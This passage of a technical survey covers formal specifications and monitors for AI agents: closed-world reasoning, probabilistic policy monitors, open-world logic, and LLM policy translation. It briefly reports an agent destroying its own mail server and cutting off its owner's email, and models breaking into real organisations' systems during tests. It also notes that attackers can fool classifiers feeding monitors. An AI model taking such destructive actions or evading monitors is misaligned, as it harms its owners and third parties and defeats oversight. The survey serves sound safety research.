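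*Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (1997) describes a method that stores *local closed-world statements* alongside the known facts. The statement LCW(Φ) means that the agent knows whether Φ is true or false for every replacement of its variables with names. When a ground atom is missing from the known facts, the agent treats it as false if a local closed-world statement covers it, and as unknown otherwise.

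For example, suppose the office assistant lists the contents of the folder `hr`. It now has LCW(in(F,hr)), so any file it did not see is not in the folder. Two of the method's inference rules are:

- **Instantiation:** a statement about all cases implies the same statement about any particular case. If the assistant knows the contents of every folder, it knows the contents of `hr`.
- **Composition:** if the agent has LCW(Φ) and also has LCW(Ψ) for every case in which Φ is true, it has LCW(Φ ∧ Ψ). If the assistant knows which files are in `hr`, and for each one whether it is secret, it has LCW(in(F,hr) ∧ secret(F)). In other words, it knows every secret file in that folder.

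The agent must also revise these statements when its information changes. Etzioni, Golden and Weld distinguish four kinds of change:

| Change to an atom | Example | Effect on the statements |
|---|---|---|
| unknown to known | the assistant reads a file's label | all survive |
| known to unknown | a command may have altered the label | those that depend on the atom are lost |
| true to false | the assistant deletes a file from `hr` | all survive |
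| false to true | the assistant moves a file into `hr` | some may be lost |

When the assistant moves a file into `hr`, it still knows which files the folder contains, because it knows about the move. But if it doesn't know whether the new file is secret, it has to drop the statement that it knows every secret file in the folder.

In their experiments, closed-world inferences took about 2 milliseconds on average, and updates about 1.2 milliseconds. The method cut the number of actions the Softbot executed by a factor of one hundred and made its planner correspondingly faster. The inference rules are sound but incomplete, so the agent sometimes looks for information it could have worked out. The agent also has to learn of every relevant change. If a colleague moves a file into `hr` without the assistant's knowledge, LCW(in(F,hr)) is false, but the assistant will still treat the new file as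 absent.

Database researchers developed a similar idea for stored tables. Amihai Motro (1989) studied when the answer to a query is complete even though the database is not, and Alon Levy (1996) studied statements that part of a table is complete. Suppose the personnel department guarantees that its list of outsiders has no gaps for people at the Berlin office. The query "which people at the Berlin office are outsiders?" then has a complete answer if the list of people there is also complete, while "which people are outsiders?" may not. The guarantee about outsiders can be written as a rule:

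```
-outside(R) :- berlin(R), not outside(R).
```

Together with the cautious rules for `allowed`, this lets the assistant send `payroll` to Berlin staff who are not on the list, and the assistant asks about people elsewhere. But the company now relies on the accuracy of `berlin` and on the guarantee, which fails whenever the personnel department records a departure late.

### Answers that hold in every possible world

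If no one can confirm that a record is complete, the monitor can consider every way of filling its gaps. Each completion of the database that fits what is known is a *possible world*. A *certain answer* to a query is one that is correct in every possible world.

Suppose the company doesn't know whether 20 of its contacts are outsiders. There are then 2^20 possible worlds, about a million, and a permission is certain only if it holds in all of them. Counting negations shows that in the office assistant's original rules, each extra `outside` fact can only remove permissions, so the world in which all 20 people are outsiders has the fewest. The monitor can evaluate the rules in that world alone, because anything permitted there is permitted in every other world. The same shortcut works for "Alice or Bob is an outsider", since both may be outsiders.

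There is no such shortcut for rules in which an unknown fact could either support an answer or rule it out. Deciding whether an answer is certain can then be co-NP-complete, even if the rules are fixed and only finitely many facts are in doubt. If any number of facts about new objects may be missing, the problem is undecidable for first-order claims. Starting from an empty database, a claim is certain exactly when it is true in every finite database, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide this.

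Using certain answers also makes the assistant very cautious. It would refuse to send `payroll` to all 20 contacts, whether each has a one-in-two or a one-in-a-million chance of being an outsider.

### Probabilities for uncertain facts

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that takes these chances into account. It uses a Datalog policy but gives each uncertain fact a range of probabilities, which can come from a classifier that looks for personal data or from tests of a tool. If a redaction tool fails k times in N trials, for example, a standard confidence interval gives an upper bound on its failure rate. The monitor then computes an upper bound on the probability that an action violates the policy, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

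Rounding each probability to true or false before applying the rules is simpler, but it can hide a risk that several facts create together. In one of their examples, an agent tries to send an outside service text based on two messages. A classifier gives a 45% chance that the first message contains protected information and a 25% chance that the second does. With a 50% cutoff, both count as harmless, so the monitor allows the call. Yet the chance that at least one is sensitive is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

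The possible dependence between facts is the main difficulty. Suppose an agent redacts file a, combines the result with file b and sends everything to a vendor. There is a 90% chance that a is sensitive, a 20% chance that b is, and a 10% chance that the redaction fails. The combined file is sensitive if a is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if b is sensitive. If all three facts are independent, the probability is:

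0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272

In the worst case, the redaction fails only when a is sensitive, which gives a 10% chance that sensitive data from a gets through. This also never happens at the same time as b being sensitive, so the probabilities simply add up:

min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.300

A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would allow the email if it assumed independence and block it if it used the worst case. The gap between the two estimates can be much larger. If a redaction tool misses a name 10% of the time and an agent runs it twice, the chance of missing the name both times would be 1% if the runs were independent. But the tool will probably miss the same name again, so the chance may still be 10%.

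Computing the exact worst case means searching over all probability distributions that fit the known ranges. Each distribution assigns a probability to every combination of true and false facts, so n facts require 2^n numbers. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead keep track only of the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They require these numbers to meet several conditions that any real distribution satisfies. Some sets of numbers meet the conditions without belonging to a real distribution, so the maximum over all of them may be too high, but it can't be too low:

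exact worst-case risk ≤ computed bound

The monitor may therefore block an action unnecessarily, but the approximation never makes it allow one whose worst-case risk is over the limit.

They tested this on runs from two agent benchmarks, Intercode-NL2Bash and ATBench, that were small enough for the exact worst case to be computed. With a limit of 50%, the results were:

| Method | Intercode: risky runs blocked | Intercode: blocked runs that were risky | ATBench: risky runs blocked | ATBench: blocked runs that were risky |
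|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding each probability | 70.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Random sampling, assuming independence | 70.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case method | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Their method averaged 221 milliseconds on Intercode and 303 on ATBench, compared with about 1 second and 7 seconds for Praline. On a third set of tasks, about leaks in cryptographic software, it took 1.9 seconds and Praline took 0.3.

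In this table, "risky" means the exact worst-case risk was over the limit. The results show that the approximation is close to the exact calculation. But Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the probabilities for both agent benchmarks at random, so we can't tell from the results how many real leaks the monitor would prevent.

The bound also becomes less useful in long runs. If an agent combines 100 files, each with a 1% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk that at least one is sensitive is 100%, because the sensitive cases might never overlap. The risk would be about 63% if the files were independent, and 1% if either all of them were sensitive or none were. Information about how the facts are related can lower the bound, but the designers have to obtain it first.

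A more serious weakness for security is the assumption that attackers can't influence how often the tools fail. If someone writes a document to fool the classifier, its measured failure rate no longer applies. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest using the tools only on trusted inputs or making them robust to manipulation, but leave testing this assumption to others.

Probabilities do not remove the closed-world assumption either. A fact that is missing from the program is false in every possible world, so a file that no classifier has examined has zero probability of being sensitive unless a rule derives otherwise. İsmail İlkan Ceylan, Adnan Darwiche and Guy Van den Broeck (2016) proposed *open-world probabilistic databases*, in which an unlisted fact may have any probability up to a fixed limit. Designers could likewise give every unexamined file a probability of being sensitive between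 0 and 5%, but the worst-case risk would reach 100% once an agent had combined 20 such files. They would also need a name for each file before assigning it a probability.

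## When the vocabulary omits objects and events

Strong negation, certain answers and probability bounds all deal with ground atoms whose truth is in doubt, such as `outside(alice)`. They can't help with a person the vocabulary doesn't name, because no ground atom mentions that person. A security team could assign the correct truth value to all 48 of the office assistant's atoms and still overlook an unnamed recipient.

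### How a proof depends on the names

Hinrichs and Genesereth demonstrate the problem with two sentences:

p(a)

∃x ¬p(x)

If `a` is the only name, the second sentence requires `p(a)` to be false, so the two sentences have no Herbrand model in common. If the vocabulary also contains `b`, they share the Herbrand model {p(a)}, in which `p(b)` is false. Under Tarskian semantics, the pair has a model in either case, and adding names never affects whether a set of sentences has a model.

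If `p` means "is an insider" and `a` is Alice, a proof that everyone is an insider fails once someone adds `b` to the vocabulary, even if they say nothing else about `b`.

Hinrichs and Genesereth fix the vocabulary in advance. If it came from the sentences instead, the set p(a), ¬p(b), ∃x ¬p(x) would have a model, but deleting ¬p(b) would also delete the name `b` and leave a set with no model. In logic programming, the standard convention is that a program's language contains only the names that occur in the program, unless its author specifies otherwise (Baral, *Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Declarative Problem Solving*, 2003).

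Heymans, Van Nieuwenborgh and Vermeir, in *Open Answer Set Programming with Guarded Programs*, show what this can do to a two-line program:

```
p(X) :- not q(X).
q(a).
```

The only stable model is {q(a)}, so `p` is true of nothing. If someone adds a fact about another object, even `birthday(b)`, then `p(b)` follows. A designer checking whether `p` could ever be true therefore gets an answer that depends on which data the program contains.

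### An unnamed recipient and a second address

Suppose the company creates a mailing list for the payroll team. The designers add the fact `person(payteam)` so that the existing rules apply to the list. No rule derives `outside(payteam)`, so the assistant may send `payroll` to it. Carla, an accountant at another firm, is on the list but has no name in the vocabulary. A proof that no outsider receives `payroll` still succeeds, because domain closure excludes Carla and the proof only has to cover the named individuals.

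The cautious rules from the previous section would make the assistant ask about the list first. But an employee who thinks of the list as internal would probably approve it. A better repair gives Carla a name and describes who is on the list:

```
person(carla).   outside(carla).   member(payteam,carla).
blocked(F,L) :- secret(F), member(L,R), outside(R).
```

This works if the assistant can see every member of the mailing list. But a list may contain other lists, and another company's mail server may not reveal who is on its lists.

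Unique names can fail in the same office. If Bob also has a private address, which the specification calls `bob_home`, the fact `outside(bob)` doesn't block it. A rule about different people is really a rule about different names. Suppose that two people must approve the release of a file:

```
released(F) :- approved(F,M), approved(F,N), M != N.
```

Alice can satisfy this rule alone if she has both an ordinary account and an administrator's account. Similarly, a limit of five files per person becomes a limit of ten for someone with two addresses.

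Designers can record known aliases with a relation `same` and extend the rules:

```
outside(X)  :- same(X,Y), outside(Y).
released(F) :- approved(F,M), approved(F,N), M != N, not same(M,N).
same(X,Y)   :- same(Y,X).
```

With `same(bob_home,bob)`, the first rule makes Bob's private address an outsider too. The second rule prevents Alice from using two accounts if someone has recorded that both belong to the same person. The third makes `same` symmetric, so the order of the names in the record doesn't matter. The second rule still treats an unrecorded alias as a different person, because the permission depends on the negation of `same`, which holds when no match is recorded.

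### Placeholders and open universes

If nobody can list all the members of `payteam`, designers can add names for unknown people. Heymans and colleagues credit Michael Gelfond and Halina Przymusinska with a 1993 version of this idea that adds k extra names to a program.

A placeholder such as `x1` does not help much by itself. The closed-world assumption makes `outside(x1)` false, so the unknown person counts as an insider. The designers also have to leave the facts about `x1` open, using the kind of rules that let the planner choose its emails:

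```
outside(x1) :- not inside(x1).
inside(x1)  :- not outside(x1).
member(payteam,x1)    :- not nonmember(payteam,x1).
nonmember(payteam,x1) :- not member(payteam,x1).
```

These rules produce four stable models. In one of them, `x1` is an outsider on the list, so `blocked(payroll,payteam)` is true. A monitor that blocks an action if any stable model prohibits it will therefore block sending the file. It will do the same for every list whose membership is open in this way, so some useful emails won't be sent.

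The result also covers at most k unknown people. One placeholder can't reveal a problem that requires two strangers, such as two outsiders approving each other's requests. For simple rules, a theorem may determine how many placeholders are enough, as it did for the 16 kinds of object in the office assistant's specification.

Heymans and colleagues remove the limit with *open answer set programming*, which allows any *universe* that contains the program's names, including an infinite one. An open answer set is a pair (U, M), where U is a universe and M is a stable model of the program grounded over U. Their two-line program has the open answer set ({a, x}, {q(a), p(x)}), so `p` can be true of something even if the data doesn't mention a second object.

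Some relations can be true only in an infinite universe. In another example from Heymans and colleagues, a system that crashes can be restored if the previous day's backup succeeded. A backup succeeds only if the previous day's backup also succeeded, and no day can come immediately before two different days. The chain of earlier backups can't return to a day it already contains, so it must go back forever. A search with any finite number of placeholders would find no case in which a system can be restored, even though the rules allow it.

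Open answer sets still assume unique names, so they don't reveal that Bob has two addresses. They also make reasoning harder. No algorithm can decide in general whether a relation can be true in some open answer set. The question becomes decidable if every rule has a *guard*, which is a positive condition that contains all the rule's variables. (Rules that merely leave an atom open need no guard.) *Guarded Hybrid Knowledge Bases* (2007) gives an example of a rule without a guard and a version with one:

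```
a(X,Y) :- not f(X,Y).
a(X,Y) :- g(X,Y), not f(X,Y).
```

In the second rule, `g(X,Y)` is the guard. A guarded rule applies only to objects that a single atom already connects. Models of such rules can therefore take the form of a tree, which a machine can search systematically even if it is infinite. The problem is still 2-EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time can grow as an exponential of an exponential.

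The office assistant's rule for `blocked` has no guard, because `secret(F)` and `outside(R)` each contain only one of the rule's variables. The designers could add the condition `request(F,R)`, which would limit the rule to pairs that someone has requested. That may be enough for a monitor. The condition `depends_on(E,D)` already guards FORGE's rule for tracking untrusted content. But the rule that requires two approvals has three variables, and none of its positive conditions contains both approvers. Designers who want decidability would have to leave that rule out or find another way to express it.

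### Open-world ontologies and closed-world validation

Many organisations describe their data with an *ontology*, a set of formulas about classes of objects and the relations between them. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard language for writing ontologies, draws on *description logics*. Most of these logics are decidable because they restrict how formulas can combine classes and relations. OWL assumes neither domain closure nor unique names, and it treats a missing statement as unknown.

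OWL is good at describing objects that nobody has named, but poor at finding errors in records. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes OWL, also publishes SHACL, a separate language for that purpose. A SHACL *shape* lists the constraints that certain objects in a dataset should satisfy, and a validator reports any violations. *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) is a working draft, and the current official version dates from 2017.

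The two languages can treat the same requirement very differently:

| Requirement | Recorded data | Conclusion in OWL | Result in SHACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file has an owner | `payroll` has no owner | an unnamed owner exists | violation |
| No file has two owners | Alice and A. Smith own `payroll` | they are the same person | violation |
| Every owner is an employee | Carla owns a file, and nothing states that she is an employee | Carla is an employee | violation |

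The second conclusion would be useful for detecting aliases. If someone had stated that Alice and A. Smith are different people, OWL would find a contradiction instead. The third is dangerous because the designers wanted to prevent outsiders from owning files, but their formula turns a mistaken record of ownership into evidence of employment. If employees may see salaries, Carla can now see them too.

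An organisation can use OWL to draw conclusions and SHACL to check records, but it should check the original records before applying OWL. W3C allows a SHACL validator to include inferred statements when it checks the data. If the validator has already inferred that Carla is an employee, the third check passes.

A *closed* SHACL shape rejects any property that the designers did not list, so it can reveal one kind of omission from the vocabulary. If someone's record contains an unexpected `forwards_to` entry, the validator reports it, whereas a set of Datalog rules would ignore it. But SHACL validation does not detect people who are missing from the data. If no record mentions Carla, validation can succeed even though she is on the mailing list.

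### Probabilities for unknown objects

Designers may also have some idea of how many objects are missing. *Unifying Logic and Probability* (Russell, 2015) gives the example of a database that lists William and Junior as Bill's children. Bill has exactly two children if we assume domain closure and unique names, but without those assumptions he could have any number from one up. Neither answer reflects what we know about the size of families.

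An *open-universe probability model* assigns probabilities to worlds that contain different objects. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language for such models. In this language, a *number statement* gives the probability of having a certain number of objects of some kind, and other statements give the probabilities of their properties and relations. The program in effect generates the objects first and then the facts about them.

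Suppose that `payteam` is equally likely to have 10, 20 or 30 members, and that each member has an independent 2% chance of being an outsider. The chance that the list contains at least one outsider is:

((1 − 0.98^10) + (1 − 0.98^20) + (1 − 0.98^30)) / 3 ≈ 0.32

If the company learns that the list has 30 members, the chance rises to 45%. A monitor could use this estimate to block the email without knowing any member's name.

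Such models can also estimate whether two names refer to the same object. According to Russell, in 2002 the citation database CiteSeer listed more than 120 books by him and Peter Norvig, because it treated different citations of the same book as separate books. An open-universe model of authors, papers and citation errors had an error rate two to three times lower than CiteSeer's on four standard sets of citations. Another model, NET-VISA, infers earthquakes and explosions from seismic signals. In 2009, it missed 11.1% of events with magnitudes between 3 and 4, compared with 27.4% for the United Nations' automated system.

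These results rely on large amounts of data about citations and earthquakes, whereas the company may have no good estimate of how many outsiders are on its mailing lists. An attacker who creates extra accounts would also make past data misleading. Computation is another obstacle. Russell wrote in 2015 that general-purpose methods were still too slow, so most real applications needed an algorithm designed for the particular model.

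Logic with probabilities added can still depend on names. Russell reports that in *Markov logic networks*, which attach weights to logical formulas, adding irrelevant objects can change the probability of an answer by an arbitrary amount. BLOG avoids this by describing which objects exist and, separately, what is true of them.

### Conditions nobody listed

A specification can also omit the conditions under which an action has its usual effect. The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list all of these conditions. McCarthy discusses it in *Circumscription* (1980) using an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The puzzle assumes that there is no bridge nearby and no hole in the boat, but its wording doesn't rule out either.

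*Circumscription* is a formal way to assume that certain relations are true of as few objects as the stated facts allow. McCarthy uses it to conclude that there is no bridge. One could object that this also leaves the boat without oars, since the puzzle doesn't mention them. He responds by adding the common knowledge that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then assuming as few obstacles as possible.

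A logic program can use negation as failure in much the same way. Suppose that an email stays private if no obstacle applies to its recipient:

```
private(F,R) :- sent(F,R), not obstacle(R).
obstacle(R)  :- auto_forward(R).
```

If the designers later learn that some people share a mailbox, they can add another rule for `obstacle` without changing the first. Until then, a shared mailbox does not count as an obstacle. McCarthy describes conclusions from circumscription as conjectures that the stated facts include everything relevant. He suggests a cautious program could look for more facts before it carries out a plan. This search helps if the program already has a relation such as `auto_forward` and needs to find out whether it holds, but it helps much less if nobody has thought of shared mailboxes.

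### Effects nobody listed

Representing the indirect effects of actions is called the *ramification problem*. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that tried to protect a secret for someone other than its owner by destroying its own mail server, which also cut off its owner's email. It could instead have asked the other person to change their password. *Agents of Chaos* compares this to the frame problem, but the ramification problem is a closer match because the agent overlooked something its action changed.

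A logical specification can contain the same mistake. In the event calculus, the relevant part might be:

```
initially(running(server)).
initially(has_mail(owner)).
terminates(delete(server),running(server)).
```

After the agent deletes the server, the program derives that the server is no longer running but that the owner still has email. Weld and Etzioni's constraint `dont-disturb(has_mail(owner))` would not prevent the deletion, because their planner checks the constraint only against each action's listed effects.

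The remedy is to define `has_mail` with a rule instead of storing it as a separate fluent:

```
has_mail(P,T) :- account(P,S), holds(running(S),T).
```

The owner's email now depends on the server, so anything that stops the server also makes `has_mail` false. A planner that tests its constraints against the resulting state, including these derived atoms, will reject the deletion. However, the designers have to know about the dependency. If the payroll system also uses that server to send password resets, they need another rule.

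### Events nobody listed

An event can be missing from the vocabulary too, in which case even a complete log doesn't help. Suppose that `internal(payteam)` means that the mailing list has no outside members, and that the specification includes one event that can change this:

```
initially(internal(payteam)).
terminates(add_guest(L),internal(L)) :- list(L).
```

On day 4, a colleague adds a second list, `advisers`, to `payteam`. Several advisers are outsiders. On day 6, the assistant checks whether `payteam` is still internal. It was internal at the start, and the log contains no event that terminates this fluent, so the program concludes that it still is.

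This conclusion is false, although the log contains every `add_guest` event that took place. Recording what the colleague did is not enough to correct it. The program also needs a rule about the effects of adding one list to another:

```
happens(nest(advisers,payteam),4).
terminates(nest(M,L),internal(L)) :- list(M), list(L).
```

With both lines, the program withdraws its conclusion from day 5 on. With only the first line, the program still derives that the list is internal on day 6, because nothing connects the new event to `internal`.

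Designers can usually find out what an agent's own tools do, but they can't list everything that other people and programs might do. They could safely account for this by adding an unknown event that may end any fluent on any day, but then the assistant could never rely on yesterday's information. Rechecking the facts that matter just before acting is more practical. The assistant would read the full membership of the list, including any lists inside it, immediately before sending `payroll`. Someone could still change the list between the check and the email, but the gap would be seconds instead of days.

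Even the assumption that an agent is cut off from everyone else can be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that a misconfiguration let models reach and break into the systems of three real organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet access.

### When the agent's model of the world changes

A term can also stop referring to anything. Suppose the company replaces its payroll file with a database that stores every salary separately. The file called `payroll` no longer exists, so the assistant can't violate the constraint against emailing it to outsiders, whatever it does with the salaries. Someone has to decide whether the constraint should now cover each salary, the whole database, or figures calculated from it as well, such as the average salary in a department of two.

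In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers agents that replace their own models of the world. Such an agent faces an *ontological crisis* if its goal refers to states or objects in the old model and has no clear meaning in the new one. For example, its goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a model based on quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them.

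An agent could avoid this problem if its goal referred only to its own sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about effects on the world, and such an agent may try to manipulate its readings.

De Blanc instead proposes translating the goal. He considers models with a finite number of states, where probabilities describe how each action changes the state and which sensor readings each state produces. The original goal gives a value U to every state of the old model. He looks for a mapping φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

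A good mapping should preserve what the models predict. To test a candidate φ, de Blanc also uses a second mapping, here called ψ, from old states to new ones. For a given new state and action:

1. Translate the new state into the old model with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of the action.
3. Translate the result back into the new model with ψ.
4. Compare it with what the new model predicts directly.

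He makes the same comparison in the other direction and also compares the sensor readings. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be tables of probabilities that describe the effects of action x in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the corresponding tables for sensor readings. The best pair of mappings minimises the total mismatch:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero if they are identical.

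De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes to be four squares long. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth square has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program searched for the best mappings from ten random starting points, and its best result was:

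| Square in the new model | Corresponding square in the old model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 1/2 each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore go to the fifth square, which is the new right end. This seems right if the designers valued the fourth square because it was the right end. But if they wanted the agent to stand three steps from the left end, perhaps because there is a power socket there, it should still go to the fourth square. Both descriptions picked out the same square in the old model, so the method can't determine from the values alone which one the designers meant.

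De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It requires finite models with the same actions and sensors, and it would take too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, the search found several solutions that no small change could improve, so some runs may not reach the best one. The method also always produces a translation, even if the old term no longer corresponds to anything sensible, because φ has to assign every new state to some combination of old ones.

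Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, list a version of this as an open problem and call it *ontology identification*. Their example is an agent with the goal of producing diamond, where diamond is defined by its arrangement of atoms. Assessing how well the agent has done requires finding the atoms in whatever model of the world it uses. This is hard if the model contains atoms in an unfamiliar form, and harder if its physics is not based on atoms.

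The office assistant can ask a person, so it does not need a general solution. Before each task, its monitor could check that every file named in a constraint still exists. If `payroll` is missing, the monitor should stop the assistant from sending salary data until someone rewrites the constraint. This check won't detect that the salaries have moved elsewhere if the file still exists.

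## Whether the formulas say what was meant

A monitor can check that a file still exists, but not that a rule about the file expresses what management wanted. If the rule is wrong, a correct proof may establish something nobody asked for. This can be worse than having no proof, because people who trust the proof may stop looking for the mistake.

Suppose that the company handbook contains the sentence "Secret files must not go to outsiders and contractors", and someone replaces the office assistant's rule for `blocked` with this translation:

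```
blocked(F,R) :- secret(F), outside(R), contractor(R).
```

The rule looks like the sentence, with a comma in place of "and". But the comma requires the same person to be both, so the rule blocks only outside contractors. Bob is an outsider and not a contractor, so the assistant may now send him `payroll`. The rule parses, and the program is still stratified and has exactly one stable model. It may even do well in a demonstration. If Frank is a freelance designer, and so both an outsider and a contractor, the assistant refuses to send him the file. The intended policy needs two rules:

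```
blocked(F,R) :- secret(F), outside(R).
blocked(F,R) :- secret(F), contractor(R).
```

If the designers ask a checker to prove that no secret file goes to an outsider, it will find Bob as a counterexample. But they may repeat the mistranslation when they write the property from the same sentence. The checker then only has to prove that no secret file goes to an outside contractor, which is true. The company has a machine-checked proof headed "Secret files do not go to outsiders and contractors" even though Bob, an outsider, has the salaries.

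Specialists make such slips too. Kamath and colleagues handwrote a formula for a shop's rule that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula accepts a payment method if it matches the original or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". They call this a faithful translation, but the formula does not test whether the gift card exists. The refund tool may reject a nonexistent card, but then the tool, not the formula, is enforcing that part of the policy.

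A single "some" can also make a rule too permissive. For requests like "delete the largest file", Palumbo and colleagues have a rule that authorises a deletion if some listing the agent has seen shows that file as the largest. By itself, this rule would let an agent delete the largest file, list the folder again, and delete the file that is now the largest. They therefore added a second rule, which denies the deletion if any listing the agent has seen shows a different file as the largest.

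### How accurately language models translate

Language models can now draft such formulas from ordinary prose. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents and cite a benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations were correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 24.8% without special training, and Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on the benchmark's own examples. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

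The benchmark uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard language for planning problems. A model receives an English description of an initial situation and a goal, along with a file that defines the possible actions, and has to write the situation and goal in PDDL. The tasks involve stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Zuo and colleagues generated the full dataset's 145,918 descriptions from templates.

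Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but most described the wrong problem. A test that only checks whether a planner finds a plan would have passed nearly all the translations.

Many formulas can describe the same goal, so comparing a translation with a reference text word for word would not work either. For example, if the only way to satisfy a goal also leaves the robot's hand empty, the goal means the same thing whether or not it mentions the hand. The scoring program first adds these implied facts to both versions. It then turns each version into a graph of objects and relations, and checks whether the objects in one can be paired with those in the other so that the graphs match. If the description asks for any tower of three blocks, the program accepts a translation that uses any three blocks.

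Some of the errors were in formatting. The models often assigned types to objects, as many published versions of these tasks do, although the action file they received did not use types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

Newer results are no better for another language, TLA+, which is used to specify systems in which many things happen at once. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models on a dataset of 205 specifications. At best, 26.6% of the outputs passed a syntax check and 8.6% passed a semantic check with a model checker. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) also found that every model was far better at writing valid specifications than correct ones. The success rate for the same outputs ranged from 18.7% down to 1.7% under several defensible definitions of "correct", so an accuracy figure means little without its definition. The papers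 appeared in June and July 2026 and do not cover models released since then.

Translating a policy for a monitor may be easier, because the translator can work with a fixed list of relations and test its rules on recorded actions. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's policy into Datalog five times. They revised each translation until it agreed with a language model that judged every recorded action against the original policy. They then used each translation in their monitor, FORGE, on three new tasks, with five runs per task. The agent completed 67 of the 75 runs, compared with all 15 under a handwritten policy. Two of the translations did as well as the handwritten policy, but under the worst one the agent completed only 10 of 15 runs.

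Seven of the eight failures had related causes. The airline allows a cancellation on any of several grounds, one of which is travel insurance combined with a covered reason, such as illness. Some translations required a covered reason for every cancellation, or required the customer's latest message to confirm it, and so blocked a customer who was entitled to cancel. The recorded actions could not expose these errors because they included only three attempted cancellations, all of which the judge considered violations. A rule that forbade every cancellation would have matched the judge's verdict on all three.

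These mistakes made the policy too strict, and the tasks exposed them because a customer went without a service. A rule that is too loose would show up only if the agent tried something the rule should have forbidden, and the agent has few opportunities to do that in three tasks.

Kamath and colleagues report a better result for their own monitor, Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, wrote the formulas for the shop's policy, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, served the customers. Qwen3-8B completed 42.11% of tasks within the rules, with 100% compliance, whether Agent-C used the generated formulas or the handwritten ones. The generated formulas contained some extra checks. If compliance was measured against the generated formulas, the 100% shows only that Agent-C enforces whatever formulas it is given. The equal completion rate is more informative, but it comes from one model serving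 ordinary customers in one shop. Two sets of formulas can produce the same score on these tasks and still differ on cases the tasks don't cover.

### Checks on a translation

Designers can look for mistranslations in several ways, and the faulty rule about outsiders and contractors shows how far each one reaches.

A *consistency test* checks whether the formulas have a model, and the faulty rule about contractors passes it. A *vacuity test* checks whether each rule can make a difference. It catches a rule that mentions `outsider` when the facts use `outside`. Under the closed-world assumption, such a rule never fires and produces no error message. The test also catches checks that succeed because they have nothing to check. For example, one of FORGE's rules requires every destination of a suspicious message to come from a trusted source, and a message with no destination satisfies this automatically.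 Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a rule that denies a suspicious message if its destination field is empty. The rule about contractors also passes the vacuity test, because it blocks Frank.

*Generated examples* do better. A program can list the kinds of case that the rule distinguishes and show a person the verdict for each:

| Recipient of a secret file | What management meant | What the rule does |
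|---|---|---|
| an insider who is not a contractor | allow | allow |
| an outsider who is not a contractor | block | **allow** |
| a contractor who is an insider | block | **allow** |
| an outside contractor | block | block |

Anyone at the company can spot the two errors without knowing any logic. With 20 yes-or-no conditions there would be over a million cases, so the program would have to select some, such as pairs that differ in one condition and get different verdicts. The examples can also describe only what the vocabulary covers. If no relation records which department people work in, the examples can't distinguish Alice in marketing from a colleague in payroll, and none will prompt anyone to object that she shouldn't see the salaries.

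Another check is to *translate the rule back into prose*. In FORGE, a language model is given the Datalog rule but not the original sentence, so it can't read the intended meaning into the rule. Here it might write "Block secret files for people who are both outsiders and contractors", and comparing that with the handbook would reveal the difference. FORGE also requires each rule to name its source requirement and each requirement to have at least one rule. This catches forgotten requirements, which translation alone would miss because they have no rule to translate.

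Designers can also *compare independent translations*. If a second person writes the correct pair of rules, a solver can search for a situation in which the two versions give different results. The smallest such situation has one secret file and one outsider who is not a contractor. The solver can't determine which version is right, but its example gives management a specific question that they can answer.

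Comparing translations works only if both use the same vocabulary. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) considers formulas about what groups of agents can bring about. Two correct translations may use different names for the same group or fact, and there is no shared model in which to compare them. The paper therefore uses six language models as judges and tests each one against an expert audit. Comparison also fails if the translators share a misunderstanding. In FORGE's experiment, the same underlying model was both translator and judge, so a condition that it misread both times would have caused no disagreement.

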